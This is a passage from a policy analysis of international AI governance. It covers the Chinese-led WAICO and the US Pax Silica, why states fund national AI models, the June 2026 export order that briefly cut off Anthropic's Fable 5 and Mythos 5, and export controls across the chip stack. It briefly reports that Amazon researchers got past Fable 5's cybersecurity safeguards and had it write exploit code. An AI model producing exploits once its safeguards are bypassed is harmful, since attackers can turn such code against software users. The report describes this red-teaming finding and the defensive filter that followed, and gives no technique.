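China has one vote among 38 in WAICO, so it can be outvoted like any other member. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), by contrast, votes depend mostly on capital, and China holds just over a quarter of them, enough to block any decision that needs three-quarters. Its influence in WAICO will have to come from money, from hosting the Secretariat and from being the member whose technology most of the others want.

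### What Pax Silica asks of its signatories

Pax Silica has no treaty, and its declaration is non-binding, but its commitments are expensive. Signatories agree to secure the whole technology stack, from minerals and energy to chips, networks and software, through joint projects, shared investment and safeguards for sensitive technology. In a Reuters report that TechCentral republished in August 2026, Michael Martina describes the aim as pushing partners toward joint projects and export controls so that they rely less on adversaries for minerals, models and chips. In return, members get access to shared investment opportunities.

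Partners commit to less under the AI Opportunity Statement, and Martina calls the agreement it expresses symbolic. They still promise a "pro-growth, pro-innovation regulatory environment" and supply chains aligned with those of the United States and the Pax Silica countries, according to PYMNTS's *US Weighs Banning Nations From Pax Silica*.

| | WAICO | Pax Silica | AI Opportunity Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
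| Form | Treaty, not in force in mid-November 2026 | Non-binding declaration | Statement of shared aims |
| Signatories | 38 (November 2026) | 25 (October 2026) | 35 (August 2026) |
| What a signatory takes on | Annual dues | Joint projects, shared investment, safeguards on sensitive technology | Light regulation, supply chains aligned with the American ones |
| What it gets | Training, joint research, help finding suppliers, a vote | Access to investment in AI projects | Closer AI ties with Washington |

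An agreement's legal form is a poor indicator of how much it burdens its members. A state can meet its WAICO obligations by paying its dues, while a Pax Silica state that acted on the declaration might have to refuse a Chinese investor or stop a profitable export.

WAICO and Pax Silica compete mainly over who supplies AI to whom, so they have left the safety of frontier models, the subject that brought governments to Bletchley Park, to the older forums and the testing institutes. The WAICO treaty does list addressing AI risks together among the organization's purposes, but the three work priorities that SESEC reports are building members' AI capacity, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN. Pax Silica's safeguards are meant to keep technology away from rivals and do nothing to make models safer.

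### Why China built its own body

China's official explanation for WAICO is that poorer countries asked for it. CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster, presented it in June as an answer to the Global South's call to close the digital divide, and Xi Jinping described it in the same terms at the opening of the July conference. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the conference that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had launched in 2023.

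Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" but did not explicitly endorse it, which the legal scholar András Hárs found striking. The phrase describes where WAICO came from and leaves open whether it is a good idea.

The official explanation has some merit. The Global Partnership on AI's entry rules let Washington or any other member keep out a government it dislikes, and only one African country belongs to the network of testing institutes. The UN bodies are open to everyone, but they write reports and hold meetings. A ministry in Zambia or Laos that wants trained engineers and cheap models gets little from any of these organizations. Thirteen African states had signed the WAICO agreement by August.

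But this does not explain why China needed to found an organization to help them, since it could have offered the same training country by country or paid for it through the UN. *WAICO emerges* (Hárs, 2026) attributes the decision to a habit of Chinese diplomacy. Where China can gain enough influence in an existing organization, as in the World Trade Organization and the World Health Organization, it works from within, because an established body carries more prestige. Where Western powers refuse to give up control, as in the IMF, it builds a parallel institution such as the AIIB. Hárs thinks WAICO is a somewhat different case, because no existing organization regulates AI, so China had not been shut out of one.

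The AIIB comparison seems closer than he allows. The OECD had the most developed AI principles and a working partnership, but China could not have joined without American consent. China could take part in the UN's AI bodies, but the General Assembly had deliberately kept them weak and the United States opposed them, so China had very little to influence there. Lipscy's theory would also predict a new organization, since a forum for AI cooperation is at least as easy to start as a development bank.

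WAICO may also be a way for its members to gain influence at the UN, which would make it a partial exit used for voice. Magliveras cites a suggestion that China will use WAICO's work to shape UN discussions, and the treaty commits the organization to promoting convergence with the UN process. WAICO's 38 signatories have about a fifth of the votes in the General Assembly. If they agree on a position before the review that begins in September 2027, they will be the largest organized group there with a shared AI program.

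A Chinese estimate reported by SESEC puts the organization's membership at 37 states, covering nearly half the world's territory and population. The population share is somewhat overstated, since recent national figures add up to about two-fifths, and more than a third of those people live in China. No EU member has signed, nor have Japan, South Korea or Australia, but seven of the eleven Southeast Asian countries in ASEAN have. Hárs suggests that Kenya and Ethiopia had little choice because they owe China for infrastructure, which is plausible but a guess. He attributes India's absence partly to Pakistan's presence, though India's place in Pax Silica is reason enough.

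Chinese diplomats present AI as a global public good, and China's open-weight models have been the best evidence that they mean it. But Martina reports that the Chinese government was considering limits on foreign access to some of the country's leading models. Such limits would weaken China's case by showing WAICO's poorer members that their new supplier can cut them off too.

### The letter to 35 governments

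In mid-August 2026, Reuters reported on an internal State Department draft addressed to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The draft stated that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". It described signing the Pax Silica declaration as a commitment that could not coexist with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft never named China, but an American official told Reuters that it was meant to make clear that "you can't have it both ways", meaning that a country that joined the Chinese framework would lose its place in the American one.

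Washington's argument is better than the letter's tone suggests. Export controls work only if every partner applies them, because technology can leak through any one member. Partners who share investment plans and information about sensitive technology need to trust each other, and it is reasonable to doubt a partner that is also coordinating its technical standards with Beijing. The official asked how a country could be a trusted partner in one ecosystem while signing up for a competing vision. Martina writes that the United States also hopes that making countries choose will deprive China of resources in the race to build the most advanced AI.

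The argument has two problems. First, the word "duplicative" is only partly accurate. WAICO offers training and a vote, while Pax Silica deals with minerals, factories and chips. They overlap where WAICO matches members with suppliers or aligns their standards, but a government could take part in the training without being involved in either. Second, a narrower rule that forbids specific technology transfers would protect the supply chain just as well without restricting membership.

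The threat of expulsion also has to be believable. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups, and the United States had welcomed it in June for its critical minerals, which Washington is eager to get from outside China. Expelling Kazakhstan would push those minerals toward China. By that logic, an institution should tolerate a good deal from such a valuable member. The best counterargument is that other governments are watching. If Kazakhstan faces no consequences for joining both, the next country has no reason to hesitate, and losing one mineral supplier might do less harm than letting the group become one that requires nothing of its members.

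It is not publicly known whether the State Department sent the letter. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when or in what form it would be sent. The department would not comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". China's embassy in Washington replied that it opposed politicizing trade and technology.

Nobody is known to have changed course either. On October 22, RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from a British defense think tank, still counted Kazakhstan in both groups and found no other country in that position among Pax Silica's 25 signatories. The leak may have deterred some government from joining the Chinese side, but the overlap was one country before the leak too, so there is no sign of this in the count. WAICO gained a signatory between early August and November.

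### Why Kazakhstan joined both

Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's minister for artificial intelligence, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in late June and the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later.

Oil makes up about half of Kazakhstan's exports, and the country's governments have been promising to diversify for decades. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev now wants AI to make the state run better and to become an export industry. Kazakhstan can't supply the technology itself. Its supercomputers, one of which arrived late because of an American export license, run on American chips, and it buys parts of several other layers of the technology from China. According to RUSI, it joined both groups because it needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules.

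Both sides also gave Kazakhstan some attention. The United States presented it as the first Central Asian country in Pax Silica. In Shanghai, President Tokayev stood at Xi's right in the group photograph and spoke second, before two prime ministers and the UN secretary-general. He opened in Mandarin and said that no country should remain only a consumer of AI. China benefited from giving a Pax Silica member such a prominent place.

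Staying in both groups makes sense for a country like this by Hirschman's reasoning, because having an alternative gives its complaints more weight in each. Dual membership is also insurance, since a country that has had one license delayed has reason to plan for a longer delay. A government that belongs to both can also carry messages between them and notice when their rules start to conflict, which may be useful to everyone if relations between Washington and Beijing get worse.

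Kazakhstan has more to lose on the American side, however. If Washington made it choose, staying in WAICO would mean losing chips that China can't easily replace, whereas leaving would mean losing some training and a good deal of Chinese goodwill. As of mid-November, Kazakhstan had signed but not ratified the WAICO agreement, which China was the first state to ratify. It could try to avoid the choice by leaving the agreement unratified for years, telling the Americans it was not a member and telling the Chinese that parliament had not yet had time to ratify. Doubtful signatories of the Council of Europe's AI convention have the same option.

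Few governments could copy Kazakhstan's bargain with the two powers, because few have minerals that both want. But joining overlapping groups is common where nobody forbids it, and Georgia has done so as well as Brazil and Serbia. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that Georgia signed the convention in September 2024. It signed the WAICO agreement less than two years later. Nobody wrote to Georgia to object, since the convention's other signatories do not treat membership as a declaration of allegiance. The pressure to choose comes from cooperation like Pax Silica's, in which one careless partner can undo everyone else's controls.

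Joining both camps makes small states harder to bully, but it also makes demanding agreements harder to reach, and the states that hedge don't bear the consequences. An organization can't ask much of its members when most of them are keeping their options open. If WAICO proposed a strict rule on dangerous AI, a government in both camps could do less in Shanghai and more in Washington. It could do the reverse if the strict rule came from Washington.

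### Singapore's refusal to choose

Singapore objected to choosing between the United States and China before AI became a diplomatic subject, and it still does. In *The Endangered Asian Century* (2020), Lee Hsien Loong, then its prime minister, wrote that Asian countries did not want to have to choose. Singapore has been less even-handed in joining AI groups. It was among the first signatories of Pax Silica, but is one of the four ASEAN countries that had not signed the WAICO agreement by August.

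Singapore keeps its Chinese connections in other ways. In April 2025 it hosted a conference where researchers from American and Chinese institutions agreed on a common list of problems, published as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). A meeting of scientists has no members, so hosting one does not count as a second membership. Singapore gets one of the benefits Kazakhstan gets from WAICO, a reputation in Beijing for being useful, without breaking any rule the Americans might write.

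The two countries differ mostly in what they would lose. Singapore depends on electronics trade and the trust of American technology companies, so exclusion from Pax Silica would hurt it badly, and it does not need the training WAICO offers. Its E, the value of leaving the American group, is therefore well below zero. Lee's principle still influences everything Singapore does short of membership, and Singapore would not welcome a letter like the August draft even though it already complies with the draft's terms.

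### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain has chosen voice, working through the G20, which includes both camps. On November 30, 2026, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants governments to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI. The compact would also cover the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and using AI for public benefit.

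The G20 is a sensible place to try. Five of its members, including China, Russia and Brazil, have signed the WAICO agreement, and at least seven, including the United States, Japan and India, are in Pax Silica. The G20 has no permanent secretariat for Washington to object to, and the country holding the presidency shapes the agenda, which Britain could not do in Paris. Neither rival group has taken up the subject, so a government could sign without contradicting anything it had promised in Washington or Shanghai.

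But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block the compact alone, and each is most likely to resist its most valuable parts. Independent checks would require letting someone outside the government or the company examine frontier models, and Kratsios's remarks in New Delhi leave little doubt that the present US administration would oppose an international version. China also has reasons to keep foreign inspectors out of its laboratories. Both governments endorsed a voluntary text in New Delhi and would probably endorse another, but it would have too little practical detail, the same fault Britain found in the Paris declaration.

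## Why do governments pay for national AI models?

A government that pays companies or universities at home to develop an AI model usually gets a weaker model than it could rent from an American company. Governments do it anyway for five main reasons: fear of losing access to foreign models; language and culture; security; industrial policy; and bargaining power. Complaining to a supplier could resolve some of these concerns, but not all of them.

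### What a supplier can fix

Complaints about language are the easiest to settle. If a rented chatbot writes clumsy Tamil, an Indian ministry can ask the supplier to improve it, and the supplier has a commercial reason to agree because tens of millions of people speak Tamil. It has much less reason to improve a chatbot's Romansh, which only a few tens of thousands of people in Switzerland speak. Complaints about culture are harder to settle because a government and a supplier may disagree about what the right answer is.

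Suppliers can resolve only some complaints about security. A supplier can agree to keep a hospital's data in the country, but an American company remains subject to American law wherever its servers are. Suppliers also set rules on how customers may use their models, and even the US government has failed to negotiate those rules away. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, refused Pentagon contract terms that allowed any lawful use, because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. A smaller country's defense ministry is unlikely to get better terms, so it has a reason to want a model without a vendor's conditions.

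Some governments pay for national models because they fear being cut off from foreign ones. Suppliers can't remove that fear, because their own governments make the decision and foreign customers can only lobby those governments. Others want a domestic AI industry, whether or not they are satisfied with foreign models. South Korea, for example, would want one even if American models were free. Governments that build models for bargaining power intend to remain customers. They exit partially to gain voice, like the state in the theory section that builds a testing institute mainly to be heard.

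### The June 2026 cut-off

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked dangerous cybersecurity requests. Researchers at Amazon got around the safeguards and had Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

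After learning of the Amazon report, the US government reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered its own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its older models kept running.

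Anthropic thought the order was disproportionate and tested the Amazon findings on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding work.

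On June 26 the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In June, OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

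### Was it a "kill switch"?

European politicians who rarely agree called the order a "kill switch" that would let Washington turn off services Europe depends on. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) treats it as a deliberate move against non-American users and lists precedents. In 2019, Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after an American executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court has lost access to American digital services under US sanctions.

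In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Théodore Christakis rejects this reading. He argues that officials wanted the models offline for everybody, since their first request reportedly covered American users too. But no American law let them quickly recall an AI model at home. Export controls were the only tool they could use immediately, and those apply only to foreigners, though Americans lost Fable 5 the same night as everybody else.

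Christakis's account of the order is convincing, but it fits the models' return less well. From June 26 until at least June 30, only American organizations had Mythos 5, while Anthropic's foreign partners, who had received it to defend their own systems, were still waiting for permission. For those few days the measure did sort users by country. Christakis also accepts that the dependence is real, because one government withdrew a tool worldwide at short notice and on undisclosed evidence. A ministry in Paris or Seoul may care more about that than about the government's motive.

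### What the cut-off changed

The European Commission's spokesman called for more technological sovereignty and warned that measures to achieve it should not discriminate against partners, combining exit with voice. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* describes researchers divided along the same line. One camp wanted large joint investments in European AI, and another thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

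Several European programs that look like responses to the cut-off began before it. On June 3, the Commission published its technological sovereignty package, which aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centers, cloud services, AI and open-source software. The Commission has not settled who will pay. Britain announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware on June 8 (DSIT, *UK AI Hardware Plan*, 2026). On the same day, the London company Cosine said it would build a British model called Lumen Sovereign with backers such as BT, HSBC and BAE Systems (Constantin, *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*, 2026). The cut-off did help these programs attract supporters, such as Vodafone, which joined Cosine's group in July.

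South Korea's response went further. Its national model project had begun in June 2025, but in July 2026 the government announced a security model for public agencies. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reported that fears about foreign access had sped up the work. At the end of August, according to *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026), Ha Jung-woo, the new standing vice chairman of the presidential council on AI strategy, cited the June order as a reason to keep building at home and warned that such controls could return at any time.

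In October the government announced a separate project to develop a frontier model. It plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), more than 20 times what it had initially put into the 2025 project, and companies must match the money. The cut-off was one cause, but in August the science ministry had also pointed to how quickly foreign models were improving. About five-sixths of the money, 3.9 trillion won, is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors, according to Nam (2026), *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. South Korea's response to an American export control therefore relies on American chips, which Washington can also control.

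### Training, adapting or buying

A government can get a national model by training one from scratch, adapting an open-weight model, or buying a foreign service and running it under local control.

South Korea has insisted on training from scratch. In January 2026 it dropped a team led by Naver Cloud, one of the country's strongest AI companies, after a dispute over its use of a component from Alibaba's Qwen models. Training from scratch costs the most, but the developers choose the data and learn skills they can reuse. Switzerland trained its Apertus models from scratch on a university budget. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing center released them in September 2025, and they are fully open, including the training method and data sources.

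Singapore first trained small SEA-LION models from scratch. For later versions, it took open-weight models from Meta, Google and Alibaba and trained them further on Southeast Asian languages. This is much cheaper, but Singapore now depends on foreign laboratories to release the next generation of models, as Perplexity did with R1 1776.

Buying gives a government the best model but the least protection against being cut off. In September 2025 the German software company SAP and OpenAI announced a service that would offer OpenAI's models to German public agencies from data centers in Germany. This arrangement addresses concerns about where data is stored, but it would not have helped against an order like the one in June, which applied to foreign nationals wherever they were. The French AI and Digital Council similarly thinks that hosting on French soil could give France leverage in negotiations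 with Washington but could not prevent a cut-off.

Abu Dhabi has mixed the approaches. One of its institutes trained the Falcon models from scratch, renting chips from Amazon for the largest, and another built K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen.

The table compares programs in six places. Most of the Indian, Singaporean and EU figures are the ones announced at launch, and the budgets cover different things, so the figures give only a rough idea of scale.

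| Program | Type | Budget | Computing power | Products and users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2025 project | From scratch | About 200 billion won ($136 million) at first | About 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips in late 2026 | Models from three teams, with uses in defense and a web portal |
| South Korea, frontier project | Probably from scratch | 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), plus private money | 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips | None yet; due to start in March 2027 |
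| United Kingdom, Sovereign AI | Support for startups, including Cosine | £500 million | Up to 1 million chip-hours per company | Lumen Sovereign, planned for government, defense, health care and banks |
| European Union, OpenEuroLLM | From scratch | €37 million | Shared European supercomputers | Open models planned for all official EU languages |
| Switzerland, Apertus | From scratch | University research funding | Up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200 chips | Open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, for researchers and companies |
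| India, IndiaAI Mission | Mostly from scratch | 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) for the whole AI program | 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for one company, Sarvam | Sarvam's models for Indian languages |
| Singapore, SEA-LION | Adapting | S$70 million (US$52 million) | Little, since others did the main training | Open models, which the Indonesian company GoTo has built on |

A cluster of 1,000 chips would use up the British allowance of a million hours in six weeks, and South Korea's planned 10,000 chips would use it up in just over four days. In December 2026 Britain also awarded its first contracts for research on sovereign AI, worth £3.1 million and £2 million (EconoTimes, *U.K. Awards First Sovereign AI Contracts Worth £5.1 Million*, 2026). They pay for battlefield software and for cheaper ways of running models on British infrastructure.

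### Is the money well spent?

South Korea's results are the critics' best evidence. The 2025 project aimed to reach 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. In August 2026 the best Korean entry, Motif 3, scored 47 on a widely used index of model performance, while the top three American models scored between 61 and 63, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). Motif 3's score was about three-quarters of the leader's. The ministry said it might back just one company instead of spreading a limited budget over several.

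It then eliminated Motif from the competition. The startup had the strongest benchmark results, and by the ministry's account its model was the best from any country outside the United States and China. But usability and practical application counted for much of the score, and Motif did worse on those, as Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. Those criteria make sense for building an industry with customers, but less sense for developing a substitute for models that Washington might withhold. The project was never clear about which aim mattered more.

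Critics also object that six allies with 1,000 chips each will train six mediocre models, when together they might have trained one good one. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, responded to the cut-off by proposing that the EU pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. Rules that favor domestic suppliers would divide the market further, but the EU's plan is mild. Only about 10 percent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble".

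Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should build smaller, efficient models and form alliances. She doubts that closing a gap of a few percentage points is worth an all-out race. South Korea's gap is much wider, which could count against her argument because it makes the country's dependence more serious, or for it because it makes catching up more expensive.

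The simplest defense of the spending is that it insures against being cut off from strong foreign models. As a rough calculation, if South Korea spreads its 4.7 trillion won over five years, it pays 0.94 trillion a year. Suppose the chance of a complete cut-off is 5 percent a year and a Korean model would prevent half the damage. The spending then breaks even if a cut-off would cost 0.94 ÷ (0.05 × 0.5), or about 38 trillion won. That is roughly 1.5 percent of the country's annual output, which seems possible for a long and total cut-off.

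The June episode was far less severe. It lasted less than three weeks and left Anthropic's older models and GPT-5.5 available, so most customers switched to a slightly weaker American model. A national model is useful as insurance only if Washington withholds several companies' models at once. Even then, a downloaded Chinese open-weight model might be enough, for much less money. South Korea's new project aims only to compete with the leading Chinese open models, so its advantage over downloading one has to come from trust and from control over later versions. Reports that Beijing may limit foreign access to its best models slightly strengthen the case for a national model.

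The argument from bargaining power holds even for a less capable model. In the game described earlier, a customer's complaint can work once leaving is slightly better than staying and accepting the loss. The domestic model therefore only has to be good enough to use, even if it doesn't match the best foreign one. A model at three-quarters of the leader's score may be good enough for drafting letters and sorting applications, so a government could credibly threaten to move that work. It could not credibly threaten to move cyber defense, where a weaker tool misses flaws that attackers may find. For this reason, Christakis warns that Europeans who say they are better off without Mythos are giving bad advice.

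Modest spending also keeps experts who can judge what a supplier is selling in the country. The French AI and Digital Council complains that France offers very few jobs designing or even evaluating frontier models, and a ministry without such experts has trouble knowing what to ask for.

### Has any program won better terms?

The June settlement does not support the bargaining argument. Anthropic's published commitments on early testing, information sharing and joint research are all to the US government, and they include no promise to notify allies. South Korea had the strongest national models outside the United States and China, but its users lost and regained access to Fable 5 at the same time as users in countries with no national program.

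This isn't surprising, because the threat put pressure on Anthropic, while the Commerce Department made the decision. A Korean model can take revenue from Anthropic, but the department loses little when Anthropic loses a customer. Anthropic already wanted to serve foreigners and spent much of June in Washington arguing for permission. In the game's terms, the institution that had taken something from the foreign customers could do without them.

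Cloud services offer better evidence that suppliers respond when they fear customers will leave. In April 2025 Microsoft promised European governments that it would go to court against any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and that it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland. European governments had been talking about leaving American suppliers, and some have since moved public agencies off Microsoft's products. But they could threaten to leave because alternative office software exists, and no national AI model was involved. Microsoft also can't guarantee that its services will continue, since a court might side with Washington.

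AI companies have made smaller concessions, but it is hard to tell whether national models prompted them. In 2025 OpenAI began letting business customers in South Korea, Japan, India and Singapore store their data locally. All four governments fund national models, but OpenAI would want to sell in those countries anyway. A fair test would compare the contracts of similar countries with and without a national model program, but governments rarely publish those contracts.

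South Korea may have more leverage through its chip industry than through its own AI models. Two days after the cut-off, *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) reported calls for Seoul to use its position in the chip supply chain. Korean companies make much of the advanced memory in Nvidia's processors, which gives Washington a reason to keep South Korea satisfied.

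## How much of the AI stack can a country leave?

A country can leave the upper layers of the AI stack within months or a few years, but no country has fully left the lower ones. South Korea can train its own model, but it does so on Nvidia's processors. Nvidia depends on Taiwanese factories, which use machines from the Netherlands, the United States and Japan.

García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) argue in *Programmable Sovereignty* that only the United States and, to a lesser extent, China can come close to controlling the whole stack. The United States also has gaps, because China dominates the supply of critical minerals and twice extended its export controls on rare earths in 2025. China is the more useful case because American export controls have restricted its access to advanced chips since October 2022 and forced it to build replacements. The costs and times below are rough estimates.

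| Layer | Who controls it | What a replacement takes | What China has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | ASML, plus American and Japanese firms | A decade or more, and many billions of dollars | Older tools and a prototype of the newest kind |
| Chips and their software | Nvidia and TSMC | At least five years and billions of dollars | Huawei's chips, which are weaker and use more power |
| Data centers and cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | One to three years to build, and often as long to move | Its own large cloud companies |
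| Models | American and Chinese laboratories | Almost nothing to download one; millions to billions of dollars to train one | Models a few months behind the best American ones |
| Applications | Thousands of companies | Weeks to months | Its own applications for most purposes |

### Chipmaking tools

The smallest circuits require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints patterns on silicon with light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines. It delivered its first prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers did not begin mass production with the technology until 2019.

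China cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. SMIC, its largest contract chipmaker, uses an older kind and exposes each layer of a chip several times, which is slower and spoils more chips. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but it had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If they are right, China will have spent more than a decade developing the machine.

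Washington does not control the whole layer, so it needs other countries' help to keep China dependent. In December 2024 the Commerce Department restricted exports of more chipmaking tools and of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, the department also offered exemptions to countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that adopted similar controls.

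The controls also cost the suppliers money. Asia Society's *Rethinking the small yard high fence* warns that they will cripple American toolmakers, and cites a New York Federal Reserve study that found significant costs for the companies whose technology the controls protect. These companies therefore have a reason to lobby for looser rules, a form of voice that China's diplomats could not easily match.

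### Huawei's chips and software

Building a new chip manufacturer is expensive even for a rich country with access to the best tools. Japan set up Rapidus in 2022 to mass-produce leading-edge chips by 2027, and Reuters reported that the government approved another $4 billion for it in April 2026. If Rapidus succeeds, Japan will depend less on TSMC, but the company uses ASML's machines and technology from IBM.

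China has had to make its own AI chips without the best chipmaking tools. Huawei designs the Ascend line of AI processors, and SMIC makes many of them. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's comparable system links 72 processors. In April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's system could do nearly twice as much computing but used almost four times as much electricity. The extra electricity use is less of a problem for China than for most countries, because China has a larger and cheaper supply than the United States.

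Software has been the harder problem. CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, has far fewer users to find its faults and build tools for it. Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would open CANN's source code, presumably to attract more. The same month, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia. DeepSeek still used Ascend chips to run the finished model. Training is more demanding because thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks, whereas a finished model needs only a few chips for each answer.

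Huawei's chips have probably improved since then, but Chinese laboratories still wanted Nvidia's in 2026. American policy on selling them has been inconsistent. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* reports that new licensing in January 2026 allowed Nvidia to resume selling the H200, one generation older than its Blackwell processors, to China. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favors tighter controls, criticizes the government for allowing such exports in exchange for a share of the revenue.

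Selling H200s to China and blocking the sales can both be defended. Every H200 a Chinese company buys is an order Huawei loses, and Huawei will find it harder to fix its software without customers. But the chip helps a Chinese laboratory train a better model now. The choice depends on whether Huawei would catch up quickly without competition from Nvidia. If it needs another decade because it lacks chipmaking tools, the sales do little to prolong China's dependence and mainly give Chinese laboratories more computing power.

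### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also rent time on Nvidia's best chips in other countries instead of importing them. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a New York Times report that one company operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data center in Johor, Malaysia. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that chips rented abroad were crucial to the development of Moonshot's Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model.

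This was legal because BIS had concluded in a 2009 opinion that export rules did not cover selling computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS confirmed that view in 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, according to Wise's *House passes Remote Access Security Act*.

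BIS narrowed the gap with a rule on November 19, 2026, meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS 2026). The rule works through the chip supplier, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Anyone who exports, resells or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

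"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the precision of its calculations. This equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s. That is less than a fifth of the 4,096 H100s that India's government allotted to one startup, Sarvam. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work between them. Data centers already over the limit when the rule appeared have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

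The rule also affects countries that only host the chips. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States. The rule covers Singapore even though it belongs to Pax Silica, the American supply chain initiative. A Malaysian university that wants a cluster for its own language model needs US approval because others in Malaysia rented chips to Chinese firms.

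Moonshot has released a major model about every six months. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely. Cornelißen estimates that its next major model, Kimi K4, would then arrive only in mid-2027. Moonshot had already canceled a $150 million deal to use Blackwell processors in an Indonesian data center, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). At the late-2026 price of a little over $7 an hour for a top Blackwell chip, $150 million would rent about 2,400 chips for a year, roughly seven times the new limit.

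Moonshot's expectation comes from anonymous sources and applies only to a complete loss of access, but it is a good indication of what Huawei's chips can't yet do. If Moonshot could buy enough equivalent chips at home, it would need money and some months to replace the rented ones, but the time between its models would not double.

### Data centers and cloud

A government with money can build a data center much faster than it can build a chip industry. Nvidia sells complete data centers, which it calls AI factories, and in some cases can have them running in 90 days. The Stanford survey *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) found that Nvidia had led or supported such projects in 25 countries by June 2026. Sales to national AI programs reportedly bring Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14 percent of its revenue.

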